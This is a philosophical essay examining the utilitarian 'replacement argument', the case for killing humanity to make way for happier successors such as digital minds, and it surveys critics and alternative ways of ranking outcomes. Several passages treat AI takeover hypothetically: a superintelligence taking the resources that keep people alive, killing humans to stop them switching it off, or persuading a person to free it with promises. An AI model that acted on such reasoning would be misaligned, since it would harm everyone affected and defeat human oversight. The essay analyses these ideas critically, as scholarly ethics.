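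*Life Extension versus Replacement* (Arrhenius, 2008) gives a simpler example. In one outcome, five billion people live for 100 years, and then another five billion live for 100 years. In the other, the first five billion live for 200 years and the second group never exists. Everyone has the same welfare per year, so total welfare is the same in both outcomes, and on the total view neither is better. The first five billion might still prefer the second outcome, because they live twice as long in it.

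The break-even point in the worked example has a simple formula. Let *g* be the successors' gain as a fraction of human welfare, *w* the welfare of a human being in one year, *T* the number of years, and *s* the suffering of each victim. Replacement produces the greater sum when

g × w × T > s

With *w* = 1, *T* = 10,000 and *s* = 1, the two totals are equal at *g* = 0.0001, a gain of 0.01 per cent. The number of victims does not appear in the formula, because each victim is replaced by one successor at a time, so the result is the same for eight people as for eight billion. The result does depend heavily on the length of the future. If both populations had only fifty years ahead of them, a gain of 1 per cent would not outweigh the suffering. Over 10,000 years, the same gain would outweigh up to 100 units of suffering per victim, more than all the good in an eighty-year life. Over a million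 years, it would outweigh up to 10,000 units per victim.

The example also assumes that there is no third option. Suppose the successors could wait until everyone now alive had died a natural death. Total welfare would then be 320 + 80,476.8, or 80,796.8 billion units, which is more than if they killed everyone today. Waiting gives up 3.2 billion units of extra welfare but avoids 8 billion units of suffering. The killing would then be wrong by the criterion of rightness. Killing at once would be better than waiting only if the successors' gain were above 2.5 per cent. In practice there might always be a better option, but the replacement argument needs only a possible case in which there is none.

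### From the world-exploder to Suboptimal Earth

Philosophers first used the objection that a theory would favour killing everyone against a different theory. Karl Popper had proposed that we aim for the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart (1958) replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. People are certain to suffer somewhat before they die naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. A negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, would have to say that the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart was sure we would consider this wicked. Knutsson adds that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same difficulty in 1955 for his own theory, on which no amount of good can make up for some evils.

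Smart thought ordinary utilitarianism "does better in these matters", because a utilitarian who counts happiness can object that the ruler would destroy all the enjoyment in people's lives. That is a good answer if nothing follows the explosion, but it doesn't require the enjoyment to belong to those particular people. If the weapon also left behind a new and slightly happier population, the ordinary utilitarian could no longer call the ruler wicked on this ground. A negative utilitarian might then be able to condemn him, if the newcomers were going to suffer more than the people he killed.

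In a passage quoted by Knutsson, Jamieson (1984) wrote in *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing* that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism because of two objections. One was the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. The other was what he called the Replacement Argument, that a utilitarian "cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive" if equally happy people, who would not otherwise have lived, replace them. According to Knutsson, academic philosophers then barely mentioned the Replacement Argument for 35 years but kept repeating Smart's objection to negative utilitarianism, and many of those who repeated it had sympathies with some other form of consequentialism.

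Knutsson revives the replacement argument with two cases. In Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on the planet, and replace them with new ones, such as genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines. This will make the future sum of welfare greater, though possibly only slightly. In Suboptimal Paradise, the victims live in a world without suffering, and their replacements will have slightly more welfare in total. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing is right in both cases. Someone might defend the killing in Suboptimal Earth by saying that the victims' world was in a bad way and needed replacing, but that defence is unavailable in Suboptimal Paradise.

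He compares these with a parallel case about negative utilitarianism. The world has become a paradise, but some suffering remains, perhaps mild and brief, and someone can kill everybody instantly and painlessly. A negative utilitarian has to approve of the killing. Traditional utilitarians also have to approve of killing everyone without replacement when the future would otherwise contain more misery than happiness.

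Knutsson claims that arguments from killing everyone are at least as persuasive against traditional utilitarianism as against negative utilitarianism, and so give nobody a reason to prefer the traditional theory. He does not claim that the replacement argument refutes traditional utilitarianism, or that negative utilitarianism is true.

Traditional utilitarians might answer that their theory favours killing everyone only in special circumstances. Knutsson replies that the same is true of negative utilitarianism, and that in some circumstances only the traditional theory favours killing everyone. In an invented example, the rest of human history would contain 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, while the successors' history would contain 300 and 200. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 60 to 100, so a traditional utilitarian would replace us, but a negative utilitarian would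 refuse because suffering would rise from 40 to 200. The claim that the traditional theory favours killing everyone in fewer possible situations would help only if somebody explained how to count possible situations.

Knutsson thinks the more important difference is the purpose of the killing. Killing to stop something worse is among the least objectionable kinds, as when a vet ends an injured animal's suffering or a police officer shoots someone about to murder a bystander. A negative utilitarian who killed everyone could claim such a purpose, but a traditional utilitarian in Suboptimal Paradise could not, because the aim there is extra happiness, and Knutsson does not think this is enough to warrant so serious an act. The contrast seems right, but the examples make the negative utilitarian's killing look easier to justify than it is. The vet acts for the sake of the animal that dies, and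 the police officer shoots the person who is the threat, whereas most of the people Smart's ruler would kill are neither in agony nor threatening anyone.

Knutsson also argues that the world as it is would be no great loss. He cites two experts who rated the lifetime welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens −8 and −7, and chickens raised for meat 3 and −8. He treats the scores as judgement calls. If he is right about how badly most sentient beings fare, a traditional utilitarian can also argue that little would be lost by replacing a miserable world with a happy one. This argument doesn't help either theory if the world being destroyed is a paradise.

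Knutsson's most radical reason is that positive welfare may not exist. When he examines his own best moments, such as major accomplishments, he finds mainly relief and nothing he would call better than neutral. If there is no positive welfare, a successor's happiness could never justify any harm. Readers who think they have enjoyed a meal or a friendship will not be persuaded, and Knutsson concedes that the disagreement may come down to fundamental judgements. His comparison of the two kinds of killing does not depend on this claim about welfare.

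He finds no clear difference between the theories in how often they would recommend killing everyone in practice. He also expects his results to carry over to other consequentialist views, including some that value things besides welfare. If beauty also counts, for instance, killing everyone might be justified if the world that replaced this one had more welfare and more beauty.

### Singer's attempt to exempt persons

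Singer spent much of his career trying to show that it is sometimes permissible to kill and replace animals that lack self-awareness, but not persons, meaning beings that are self-conscious and to some degree rational. McMahan examines this attempt in detail and concludes that it fails.

Singer was then a preference utilitarian, who held that killing a person is wrong mainly because it frustrates that person's desire to go on living. A fish has no such desire if it has no idea of its own future. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this makes no difference, because if other people's preferences can outweigh a person's desire to live, the preferences of newly created people should be able to outweigh it too.

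Singer answered with what he called the debit view of preferences. On this view, creating a desire and then satisfying it is like running up a debt and paying it off, which leaves nobody better off. We do not make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. A successor's satisfied desires would therefore not make up for the frustrated desires of the dead.

McMahan thinks this might be true of thirst but cannot be true of desires in general. Nobody is born with ambitions or attachments. If acquiring and satisfying them only brought people back to zero, satisfied desires could never make a life good, and unsatisfied ones would make it bad. No life could be worth living, and it would be wrong to have children. To avoid this, Singer allowed that pleasure, love and knowledge have value whether or not anyone desires them, and that this value can justify creating people even though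 some of their desires will go unsatisfied. But if such value can outweigh unsatisfied desires, enough of it in the lives of newcomers could also outweigh a victim's desire to live. Singer could prevent this by holding that no amount of such value ever outweighs desires, but then having children would be wrong again.

Singer has since become a hedonistic utilitarian, who holds that only pleasure and pain matter. McMahan argues that this change doesn't affect whether persons are replaceable. Whether a utilitarian identifies welfare with pleasure or with satisfied preferences, people are replaceable if the theory gives us reason to produce welfare by creating people who will have it.

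McMahan believes there is some reason to create happy people, but a much weaker one than the reason not to kill those who exist. That would rule out killing one person to create one slightly happier person, but not killing one person to create a sufficiently large number of happy people, and a long-lived successor population could be very large. For this reason, among others, he rejects every form of utilitarianism and relies on constraints against killing.

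### Accepting the conclusion

richard_ngo (2019), in *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, asked utilitarians whether they "bite the bullet" on Suboptimal Earth, which is to say, accept that the killing would be right. Some do. They need not like the idea, or trust anyone who proposed it, but they think the case against it is weaker than the case for the theory.

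Their usual ground is impartiality. If a year of happiness is equally good in anyone's life, they see no reason to prefer that the happiness be ours, any more than a fair-minded official would favour relatives. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, describes this attitude with a formula that he uses to argue for a different one. An agent multiplies the wellbeing *w* of each individual *i* by a number *c*, between 0 and 1, for how closely that individual is connected to the agent's own identity, and then adds up the results:

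S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

An egoist sets the weight *c* at 1 for himself and 0 for everybody else, while a utilitarian sets it at 1 for every sentient being. Hendrycks says that an AI with a utilitarian's weights would willingly give way to any system that produced slightly more wellbeing, and he thinks the right weights lie between these extremes. Small differences in weight can change the result. In the example of the eight billion, a human who gave successors 1 per cent less weight than fellow humans would prefer that humanity continue.

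A utilitarian can reply that the formula describes what someone cares about without showing which outcome is better, since a nationalist could use the same formula with different weights. But impartiality alone does not justify replacement. Someone who holds the prior existence view can be perfectly impartial among all those who exist or will exist anyway and still see no reason to create anyone else. The utilitarian also needs Singer's claim that creating happy beings is good if creating miserable ones is bad.

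The other ground is distrust of the intuition that the killing would be wrong. In an appendix to the version of the paper on his website, Knutsson (2017) describes how utilitarians have defended killing in smaller cases. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks that a doctor ought to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, if there are no bad side effects. He attributes our resistance to an emotional reluctance to kill at close quarters with physical force. In his view, this reluctance evolved as a rough guide and has no moral relevance in itself. This explanation fits the doctor better than it fits Smart's ruler, whose act still seems wicked even though he uses no physical force on anyone and could act from another continent.

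Utilitarians could say instead that we fail to grasp how many successors there would be, or how happy they would be. Knutsson doubts this, and he points out that the cases don't require large numbers or extraordinary happiness. The formula for the worked example supports him, since its result doesn't depend on the number of victims. Killing eight islanders to make room for eight slightly happier ones also seems wrong, even though anyone can picture eight people.

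*Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post by a utilitarian who accepts replacement, disputes the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that we should cherish and keep the valuable things that exist, and not simply swap them for better ones. For example, parents would not press a button to exchange their child for a slightly better child. The post argues that people would feel this way even if Cohen were wrong, because status quo bias, our irrational preference for things as they are, is enough to produce the feeling.

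That may explain some of our attachment to the present world, but it does not obviously explain the objection to killing. Suppose a machine built centuries ago will kill everyone tomorrow and replace them with happier successors unless somebody switches it off. The default is now to leave the machine alone. Hardly anyone would hesitate to switch it off, which suggests that people object to the deaths and not merely to changing what was going to happen. A defender of the bias explanation could answer that the status quo people favour is the existing population, but people object much less when generations replace one another through natural death, which changes the population just as completely.

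The post also argues that Cohen's followers must say how bad a replacement is. If replacement counts as a fixed loss of 1,000 units, a child who would be 1,500 units happier would justify it. A commenter replies that this should not trouble a moderate, who thinks only that replacement needs a much larger improvement than utilitarians require. But the moderate would also have to accept replacement if the improvement were large enough.

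McMahan offers a comparison in which our intuitive response is harder to attribute to bias or to large numbers. We can save a twenty-year-old, who will then live to 80, or create a new person who will live to 60. Either choice adds sixty years of good life. McMahan finds it difficult to believe that our reason to create the new person is as strong as our reason to save the existing one. A total utilitarian has to say that it is, other things being equal, and could defend this by the same appeal to impartiality. Someone who accepts all this about imagined cases can still deny that killing everyone will ever be the best act available to a real person.

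## Whether killing and replacing could be the best act in practice

Some stories describe a murder that would be right according to utilitarianism. Utilitarians commonly keep the theory and reply that the story is unrealistic. They argue that in real life, a doctor who killed a patient for the organs would probably go to prison, and patients would stop trusting hospitals, so the results would be worse than if the doctor had done nothing. Knutsson considers whether this reply also works for killing everyone. It works only if anyone who could actually kill and replace humanity would always have another option with better results.

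### What killing gains over waiting

In the invented example of the eight billion, waiting until everyone now alive had died a natural death was better than killing them if the successors would be only 1 per cent happier. (Waiting means that nobody has children in the meantime, and whether people would agree to this is a separate matter.) Another alternative is to share the world, if there is room for both populations at once. The totals, in billions of units, depend on how much happier the successors are:

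| | Successors 1% happier | Successors 10% happier |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Kill everyone now | 80,792 | 87,992 |
| Wait forty years | 80,796.8 | 87,968 |
| Share the world for forty years | 81,120 | 88,320 |

Killing is 4.8 billion units worse than waiting if the gain is 1 per cent, but 24 billion units better if the gain is 10 per cent. The two are equal at a gain of 2.5 per cent, because forty years of extra welfare then offset the one unit of harm that each victim suffers.

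The length of the future makes no difference to this comparison, although it mattered a great deal when the only alternative was for humanity to continue. If the successors are coming anyway, they will enjoy the later millennia whether or not anyone kills us, so killing us would affect only the next forty years.

But waiting is better by only 4.8 billion units, which is 0.6 of a unit for each of eight billion people, or 1.5 per cent of the welfare they would enjoy in their remaining years. If childlessness, or the gloom of belonging to the last generation, reduced their welfare by more than that, killing would be the better option even at a gain of 1 per cent. With a painless method, any gain at all would favour killing, since there would be no suffering to weigh against it.

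The calculation also favours killing the young, who, on the deprivation account, lose the most by dying. Killing someone with five years left raises the total only if the successor is more than 20 per cent happier, but for a newborn with eighty years left, a gain of just over 1.25 per cent is enough.

If sharing the world with people takes nothing from the successors, it beats killing by 328 billion units however happy the successors are, because it adds humanity's forty years to the total. So killing can be best only if the successors need something that living people use, such as energy or materials, or if they can get started sooner without people.

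Both can look enormous if the successors are going to settle space. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives we lose by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has roughly ten trillion stars. If computers powered by those stars ran simulated human minds, we would lose about 10²⁹ potential lives for each second of delay. If only biological humans lived there, the loss would still be more than ten trillion a second.

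A forum post, *the astronomical sacrifice dilemma*, applies this to a superintelligence that faithfully pursues the goal people have given it. If the goal is to create as much value as possible, the machine might take the resources that keep people alive and use them to get into space sooner. At the higher of Bostrom's rates, a delay of a tenth of a billionth of a billionth of a second loses as many potential lives as there are people on Earth, and asking for our consent would take longer than that.

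A commenter objected that this reasoning has no stopping point. If each generation is sacrificed for a larger future, nobody ever gets to enjoy one of those futures. The post's author replied that the reachable universe is finite, so one future must be the last and largest, and that long periods might pass between sacrifices. This reply seems to resolve the paradox, but it still allows many generations to be sacrificed before the last one.

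Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care much more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so settling them a few decades late loses a tiny fraction of what they could support, while never settling them loses all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, killing everyone to save forty years would make the expected outcome worse if it raised the risk of failure by more than about one in 25 million.

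It is hard to believe that any attempt to kill eight billion people would be so safe. Knutsson thinks artificial general intelligence, a machine with at least human-level ability in a wide range of areas, is one of the more feasible means of causing human extinction, and might well leave many sentient beings behind. But he points out that unleashing such a machine could go wrong, which might prevent the happy future or even fill the future with suffering. He finds it plausible that a careful, peaceful approach would be best on a traditional utilitarian view.

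The same arithmetic can also favour killing people. If left alive, they might try to switch their successors off, and the chance that they would manage it could easily be greater than one in 25 million. Knutsson also mentions that a machine might kill us to stop us interfering with its plans. The forty years then hardly matter compared with whether attacking humanity is more dangerous than living alongside it. For almost anyone, attacking would be more dangerous, but that depends on how well people could resist.

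### Room for both

Carl Shulman does not call himself a utilitarian, but he has more sympathy with consequentialism than most people. In an online discussion of Suboptimal Earth, he thought that killing and replacing existing people was even more absurd because there are so few of us compared with the populations that space could hold. In his view, anyone with billions of galaxies to use would have to be absurdly single-minded and overconfident to refuse existing people a single galaxy, or even one solar system.

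He was agreeing with a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines a machine that maximizes pleasure by converting the reachable universe into whatever produces it most efficiently. Human brains are not very efficient at this, so we would probably all die. Bostrom would be inclined to set aside the Milky Way for people, animals and their descendants, and let the machine convert the other hundred billion galaxies.

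Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give an example of such a compromise in which digital minds that are extremely good at turning resources into welfare receive 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. It may also be more than 90 per cent as good by ordinary human standards as humans keeping everything, because 0.01 per cent of the wealth of a civilisation spread through space would be vastly more than people have now.

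Sparing humanity would sacrifice only a small percentage of the possible pleasure, but a total utilitarian has to compare absolute amounts. Häggström makes this objection to Bostrom's Milky Way reserve in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). What happens in the other galaxies is the same either way, so he thinks it should have no bearing on the choice. Within the Milky Way, Bostrom might be choosing a population of 1 followed by 24 zeros over an even happier one of 1 followed by 45 zeros. If the pleasure-maximising theory is true, choosing the smaller population would dwarf every immoral act ever committed on Earth. Häggström adds that a murderer can't excuse himself by pointing out that more than seven billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the reserve, but doubts that it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

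Bostrom's estimates in *Astronomical Waste* imply that the power of a single star could run about 10^25 human-like minds at once. Leaving just the Sun to eight billion people would then mean giving up more than a thousand trillion minds for every person spared. The Sun is only one of about ten trillion stars in the supercluster, but the sum of welfare would still be greater if the successors had it as well.

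So a total utilitarian needs some further reason to share, and avoiding conflict may be one. If taking the last 0.01 per cent would mean a fight in which the successors' side had more than one chance in 10,000 of losing everything, settling for 99.99 per cent would have the better expected result. Shulman argued similarly that utilitarians should want to commit in advance not to ruin things for people with other values, because they can gain more from trade and cooperation than from conflict. He thought even a completely convinced consequentialist would have wanted to make this commitment before knowing who would end up with power.

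Knutsson replied with the case of a totalitarian leader who dominates the Earth so completely that there is no tactical reason, such as avoiding defeat or gaining from trade, to consider anyone else's wishes. This leader can kill and replace everyone, or everyone except a few close allies, and has never promised not to. Knutsson asked whether refraining would still be the best act for such a person, and whether human beings can bind themselves so firmly in the first place. Even if most people could, one exception could kill everyone.

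Shulman answered that a ruler like this would still have pragmatic reasons not to kill. The ruler might be living in a computer simulation set up to see how such a person would behave, or might one day meet aliens who cared how he had treated his subjects. His choice might also be evidence of what similar rulers on other planets, with other ideologies, would do with the people in their power. Knutsson discusses a version of this last point in his paper. If the universe is large enough to contain many similar agents, someone who decides to kill everyone should expect more of them to do things that he would hate. In the discussion, however, Knutsson objected that all this is complicated and speculative, and that a new discovery in physics could make distant agents irrelevant and so remove this reason for sparing the victims.

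Shulman accepted that if we stipulate these reasons away, such a ruler would commit atrocities. He concluded that everyone else should stop people with such views from gaining unaccountable power while they still can, for instance by insisting on transparency. This is good advice, but it does not answer the objection to total utilitarianism. The criterion of rightness applies to the ruler's opponents too, so if the killing would lead to the greatest sum, a utilitarian would have to say that they were wrong to prevent it. Shulman can avoid this conclusion because his main objection to the killing comes from contractarianism, the view that morality consists of terms that people with different aims could agree to live by.

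### Doubts about the successor

The totals so far include welfare for the successors, but if the successors are machines, nobody can be sure they have any. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness or something only a living body has is also needed. A machine's reports about its feelings aren't good evidence either, because a system that has learned from human writing could describe joy convincingly without ever having felt it.

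Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed machine could be conscious. They also note that many theories of consciousness precise enough to apply to computers appear to count extremely simple systems as conscious, which may be a reason to distrust those theories. They have less doubt that machines could have preferences, at least if a preference is just whatever best explains an agent's behaviour. But on that definition, a machine's only preference could be that at least fourteen stars exist, and it would be completely satisfied. Someone who thinks welfare consists in satisfied preferences must decide whether a universe full of such machines would be good.

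A utilitarian who is uncertain can multiply the successors' welfare by the chance that they have any. In the example, humanity would reach a total of 80,000 billion units if it continued. Successors who were 1 per cent happier would reach 80,800 billion, less 8 billion for the victims' suffering. If the successors have welfare with probability *p* and otherwise feel nothing, killing everyone has the better expected result than letting humanity continue only when

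*p* × 80,800 − 8 > 80,000

That requires *p* to be above about 99 per cent. Hardly anyone could be that sure about the inner life of a new kind of mind. But if the successors would have ten times our welfare, *p* only has to be just above 10 per cent.

More generally, if the successors would have *k* times our welfare, the probability has to be above roughly 1 in *k*. So the larger the improvement, the more doubt it takes to rule out replacing us. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that sustains one human being for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 times as much life, and if the lives were as good as ours, a chance of just under 1 per cent would suffice. They also think it likely that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than we do, and so have thousands of years of experience in a calendar year.

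The probability needed is higher if the successors might be miserable. Suppose they will have either ten times our welfare or suffering as great as that welfare would have been. Killing everyone then has the better expected result only if the chance of happiness exceeds about 55 per cent, instead of 10. Shulman and Bostrom take this danger seriously because the techniques that could make digital minds extremely happy could also make them suffer more than any human can.

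Uncertainty is also a reason to wait. Suppose there is an even chance that the successors would have ten times our welfare and an even chance that they would feel nothing. Killing and replacing everyone now has an expected total of about 400,000 billion units of welfare, five times what humanity would reach by itself. If humanity instead carried on for forty years while researchers settled the matter, and was replaced only if the successors turned out to be happy, the expected total would be about 438,600 billion. The delay loses little welfare and avoids replacing humanity with beings that feel nothing. This assumes, however, that forty years of research could settle the matter.

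Another participant in the discussion with Shulman imagined a superintelligent machine that asks you to press a red button. The machine promises that, once freed by the button, it will turn the whole galaxy into an eternal, blissful simulation. If only expected total welfare matters, the machine can make up for your distrust by promising more, unless the probability that it will keep its promise falls faster than the promise grows. That might happen, since a larger promise presumably deserves less trust, but nothing guarantees it. A person who refuses however large the promise becomes is probably not relying on expected welfare alone.

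### Dispositions that rule out the killing

Even a utilitarian who accepted all of these calculations might do best never to make them. Hare argued for something like this in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which separates two levels of moral thought. At the critical level, an impartial and fully informed thinker, whom he calls an archangel, works out what would be best. At the intuitive level, people he calls proles follow simple principles they feel strongly about. We all play both roles at different times, and we use critical thinking to choose the principles we live by the rest of the time.

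The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that the benefits of acting on a principle can differ from the benefits of accepting it. A rule that permitted adultery only when a marriage was already breaking up might have better results than a complete ban, if people really kept to it. But a would-be seducer easily persuades himself that a marriage is breaking up, so it may be better for people to accept the complete ban.

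Rulers are good at persuading themselves too. In the example with a gain of 1 per cent, a ruler who kills everyone instead of letting humanity continue adds 792 billion units if he is right about the successors, but loses 80,008 billion if they feel nothing. Even if rulers who became convinced that they should kill everyone were right 99 times out of 100, they would do more harm than good on average, and no actual ruler has such a record. A person who would never do it or even consider it has a much safer character. Knutsson mentions that utilitarians could also defend this disposition on the grounds that other people would sense something wrong with someone who was open to killing everyone, which would make it harder for that person to do good in other ways.

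Knutsson does not think any of this answers the replacement argument. Hare's approach is advice about how to think, and it doesn't change the criterion of rightness. If killing everyone would lead to the greatest sum, a person with the best possible character who refuses to do it still acts wrongly by that criterion. Knutsson adds that the best dispositions may differ between people, and that it might be best for at least one president, dictator or corporate leader to be prepared to kill everyone in special circumstances. If people should sometimes calculate, a choice with stakes this high seems a strong candidate. Hare himself thought critical thinking was necessary in highly unusual cases, and this is one.

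His point about enormous stakes is less convincing than his point about the criterion. High stakes make a mistake worse without making a person better at calculating, so a utilitarian could reasonably hold that whether to kill everyone is the last thing anyone should decide by calculation.

One person may also be unable to think at both levels. Bernard Williams objected that our moral responses are ways of seeing a situation, and that nobody can see it that way while also seeing it as the archangel does, with those responses as mere means to the best result. Hare replied that a commander in battle can think about tactics, the aim of victory and the principles of warfare at the same time. But the commander's principles exist to help him win, and he would drop one if following it were about to lose him the battle. Someone who would drop the ban on killing everyone for the same kind of reason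 isn't very firmly disposed to follow it.

In any realistic case, a utilitarian has strong reasons not to kill and replace humanity. Waiting or sharing would probably do better, and anyone who felt sure of the opposite would probably be mistaken. But these reasons depend on the killer's alternatives and on how the successors would fare. They don't make the killing wrong in itself. Suppose two rulers each kill eight billion people, with the same suffering, to make way for successors who are certain to flourish. Neither had room for both populations, but each could have waited forty years. The first ruler's successors are 2 per cent happier than we are, and the second's are 3 per cent happier. By the utilitarian criterion, the first ruler acted wrongly and the second acted rightly, although both rulers' victims lost equally much.

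## Ways of ranking outcomes that give the victims more weight

Consequentialists do not have to rank outcomes by total welfare. Someone who dislikes the replacement argument can remain a consequentialist and look for a ranking that gives the deaths more weight.

Arrhenius's pure case of life extension versus replacement is useful for testing such rankings. In one outcome, five billion people live for 200 years. In the other, they live for 100 years and then a different five billion do the same. The total view ranks the two outcomes as equally good. Arrhenius reports a widespread opinion that the longer lives are better, perhaps even if they contain somewhat less total welfare. He thinks many people hold this opinion because they want to avoid making anyone worse off when nobody else benefits. The first five billion lose a century if they die at 100, and on this reasoning the second five billion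 don't benefit from being created, because none of them would have been worse off if they had never existed.

A ranking that captured this opinion might also protect people from replacement. But the pure case holds total welfare fixed, and successors might be happier than we are. In the invented example, eight billion people aged 40 could either live for another 10,000 years or die and be replaced by successors, and a gain of only 1 per cent put replacement ahead by 792 billion units. A ranking blocks the replacement if it gives the victims enough extra weight to outweigh that lead.

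### A charge for every new life

Critical-level utilitarianism, which the philosopher John Broome has defended, subtracts a fixed amount from the welfare of each life before adding up. If *u* is the welfare of each individual *i* over a whole life and *k* is the critical level, the value of a population is

V = Σ (uᵢ − k)

A new life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds *k*. In the pure case, replacement adds five billion lives, so we subtract *k* five billion more times, and the outcome with longer lives ranks higher.

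In the example, if humanity continues, 124.5 further generations of eight billion follow the people now alive, for a total of 996 billion new lives. (The last generation counts as half because it is halfway through its life when the 10,000 years end.) If successors take over at once, there is time for 125 generations, or 1,000 billion new lives. The deduction for the victims is the same in both outcomes, because they have been born either way. Replacement therefore has an extra deduction of 4 billion × *k* for its additional new lives, which exceeds its lead of 792 billion only if *k* is above 198.

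An ordinary life of eighty years contains 80 units. At a critical level of 198, it would count as −118, and humanity's future would be a disaster even if nobody replaced us. Leaving out the charge for people already born, the future would be worth about −117,200 billion units if humanity continued. Killing everyone and creating nobody would be worth −8 billion, for the suffering of the victims. So a critical level high enough to rule out the replacement would make it better to kill everyone and leave the world empty than to let humanity carry on. (Letting everyone die childless of old age would be better still.)

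Even at a moderate critical level, replacement can rank higher if the successors live longer than we do. Suppose they are no happier per year but each live 800 years, as machines perhaps could. They would need only 100 billion lives to fill the 10,000 years. At a critical level of 40, the future would be worth about 40,000 billion units if humanity continued and about 76,000 billion if the successors took over. Under this rule, a given amount of welfare is worth more when it is spread over fewer lives, regardless of whose lives they are.

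Arrhenius makes a similar point about a couple who can have a second child only by shortening their first child's life. The first child would live eighty very good years without a sibling but only forty-one with one, and the sibling would live eighty. If the critical level equals forty very good years, the second child's life adds forty to the total and the first child's loss subtracts thirty-nine. The rule then implies that the couple should have the second child, and to avoid this we would have to raise the critical level further.

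His main objection is what he calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people whose lives are worse than nothing can be better than adding people with good lives. At a critical level of 198, for example, two people with ordinary lives of 80 count as −236 together. One person whose life is worth −30 counts as −228, so it would be better to create the one miserable person than the two happy ones. Arrhenius also shows that a large enough population of good lives just below the critical level would be worse than any number of people being tortured, however badly.

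Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the average welfare of a life, and it also prefers the longer lives in the pure case. But it gives the victims little weight in the example. The average life from now on contains 80 units if humanity continues and about 80.5 if everyone is killed, because eight billion shortened lives hardly affect an average that includes 1,000 billion slightly better ones.

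Prioritarianism may look more promising, since on this view a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. One way to express this is to take the square root of each person's lifetime welfare before adding up:

V = Σ √uᵢ

Raising someone's lifetime welfare from 0 to 25 then adds 5 to the total, and it takes a further 75 units to add another 5. This ought to help the victims, whose lifetime welfare falls from 80 to 39 (forty good years, less one unit for the manner of their death). But suppose that the successors are not even slightly happier than we are. In billions:

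| | Humanity continues | Successors take over |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 × √80 = 72 | 8 × √39 = 50 |
| People or successors created later | 996 × √80 = 8,908 | 1,000 × √80 = 8,944 |
| Total | 8,980 | 8,994 |

Taking the square root of the welfare in each life ranks replacement 14 billion higher than letting humanity continue, whereas the total view ranks it 8 billion lower. The square root gives the most weight to the first units of welfare in a life, so starting new lives adds more value than is lost by cutting eight billion lives short. The successors could be about 0.3 per cent less happy than we are and replacement would still rank higher.

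A prioritarian could instead take the square root of each year's welfare, so that starting new lives would get no extra weight. Negative numbers have no real square root, so the victims' suffering would need a separate weight. Each unit of suffering would have to count about fifty times to block a gain of 1 per cent. Knutsson compares only negative and traditional utilitarianism in detail, but he expects that arguments that appeal to killing everyone would work in much the same way against prioritarianism.

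The two rules can also be combined. Arrhenius mentions that Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson have proposed a critical-level view with such a flattening curve, though he thinks this makes no difference to his objections. If the curve is the square root of lifetime welfare, the critical level would have to be about 216 to block a gain of 1 per cent, even higher than before.

### What the victims could have had

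None of these rules asks whether a person who loses welfare could have kept it. On the view that Arrhenius calls comparativism, an outcome is worse if people in it are worse off than they could have been. He says that several people suggested it to him in conversation, including Bostrom and the philosopher Julian Savulescu. A person suffers a comparative harm if she exists in two of the available outcomes and is worse off in the one that comes about. Nobody suffers a comparative harm by never existing. If *W* is total welfare, *C* is total comparative harm and *h* is the extra weight we give it, then

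V = W − h × C

In the example, each person could have had forty more units but gets −1 instead, a comparative harm of 41. For eight billion people, this comes to 328 billion. At a gain of 1 per cent, replacement still ranks higher by 464 billion if the extra weight is 1. An extra weight above about 2.4 would prevent this, which doesn't seem excessive. At a gain of 10 per cent, the extra weight would have to be above about 24 to prevent it.

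Comparativism is much more plausible if the successors could wait until everyone now alive has died naturally. On the total view, killing everyone is better than waiting whenever the successors would be more than 2.5 per cent happier than we are. With an extra weight of 1 on comparative harm, they would have to be more than 105 per cent happier, however long their future was. Most people would condemn both of the rulers whose successors are 2 and 3 per cent happier than we are. On the total view, only the first acts wrongly, but on comparativism both do unless the extra weight is tiny.

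Some of its difficulties are technical. Suppose that there are three possible outcomes and three groups of people:

| | Group X | Group Y | Group Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 10 | 5 | – |
| Outcome B | – | 10 | 5 |
| Outcome C | 5 | – | 10 |

If we compare the outcomes two at a time, the ranking is circular: A is worse than B because it harms Y, B is worse than C because it harms Z, and C is worse than A because it harms X. Arrhenius avoids this by comparing what each person gets with the best that person could have had in any available outcome. Each outcome then contains the same amount of harm, and all three are equally good. But this makes the value of an outcome depend on what else was possible. If X could also have had 15 in a fourth outcome, A and C both become worse than B, even though what people get in those three outcomes hasn't changed.

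Another problem concerns people who don't exist yet. Suppose we can give a future group lives worth 10, give the same group lives worth 8, or create a different group with lives worth 7. With an extra weight of 1 on comparative harm, the second option counts as 6, because its members' lives are worth 2 less than they could have been. It ranks below the third option, even though its members have better lives than the third group would. This could not justify killing anyone now alive, since existing people suffer a comparative harm if they die. But it could make successors with worse lives preferable to a later generation of humans whose own lives could have been slightly better.

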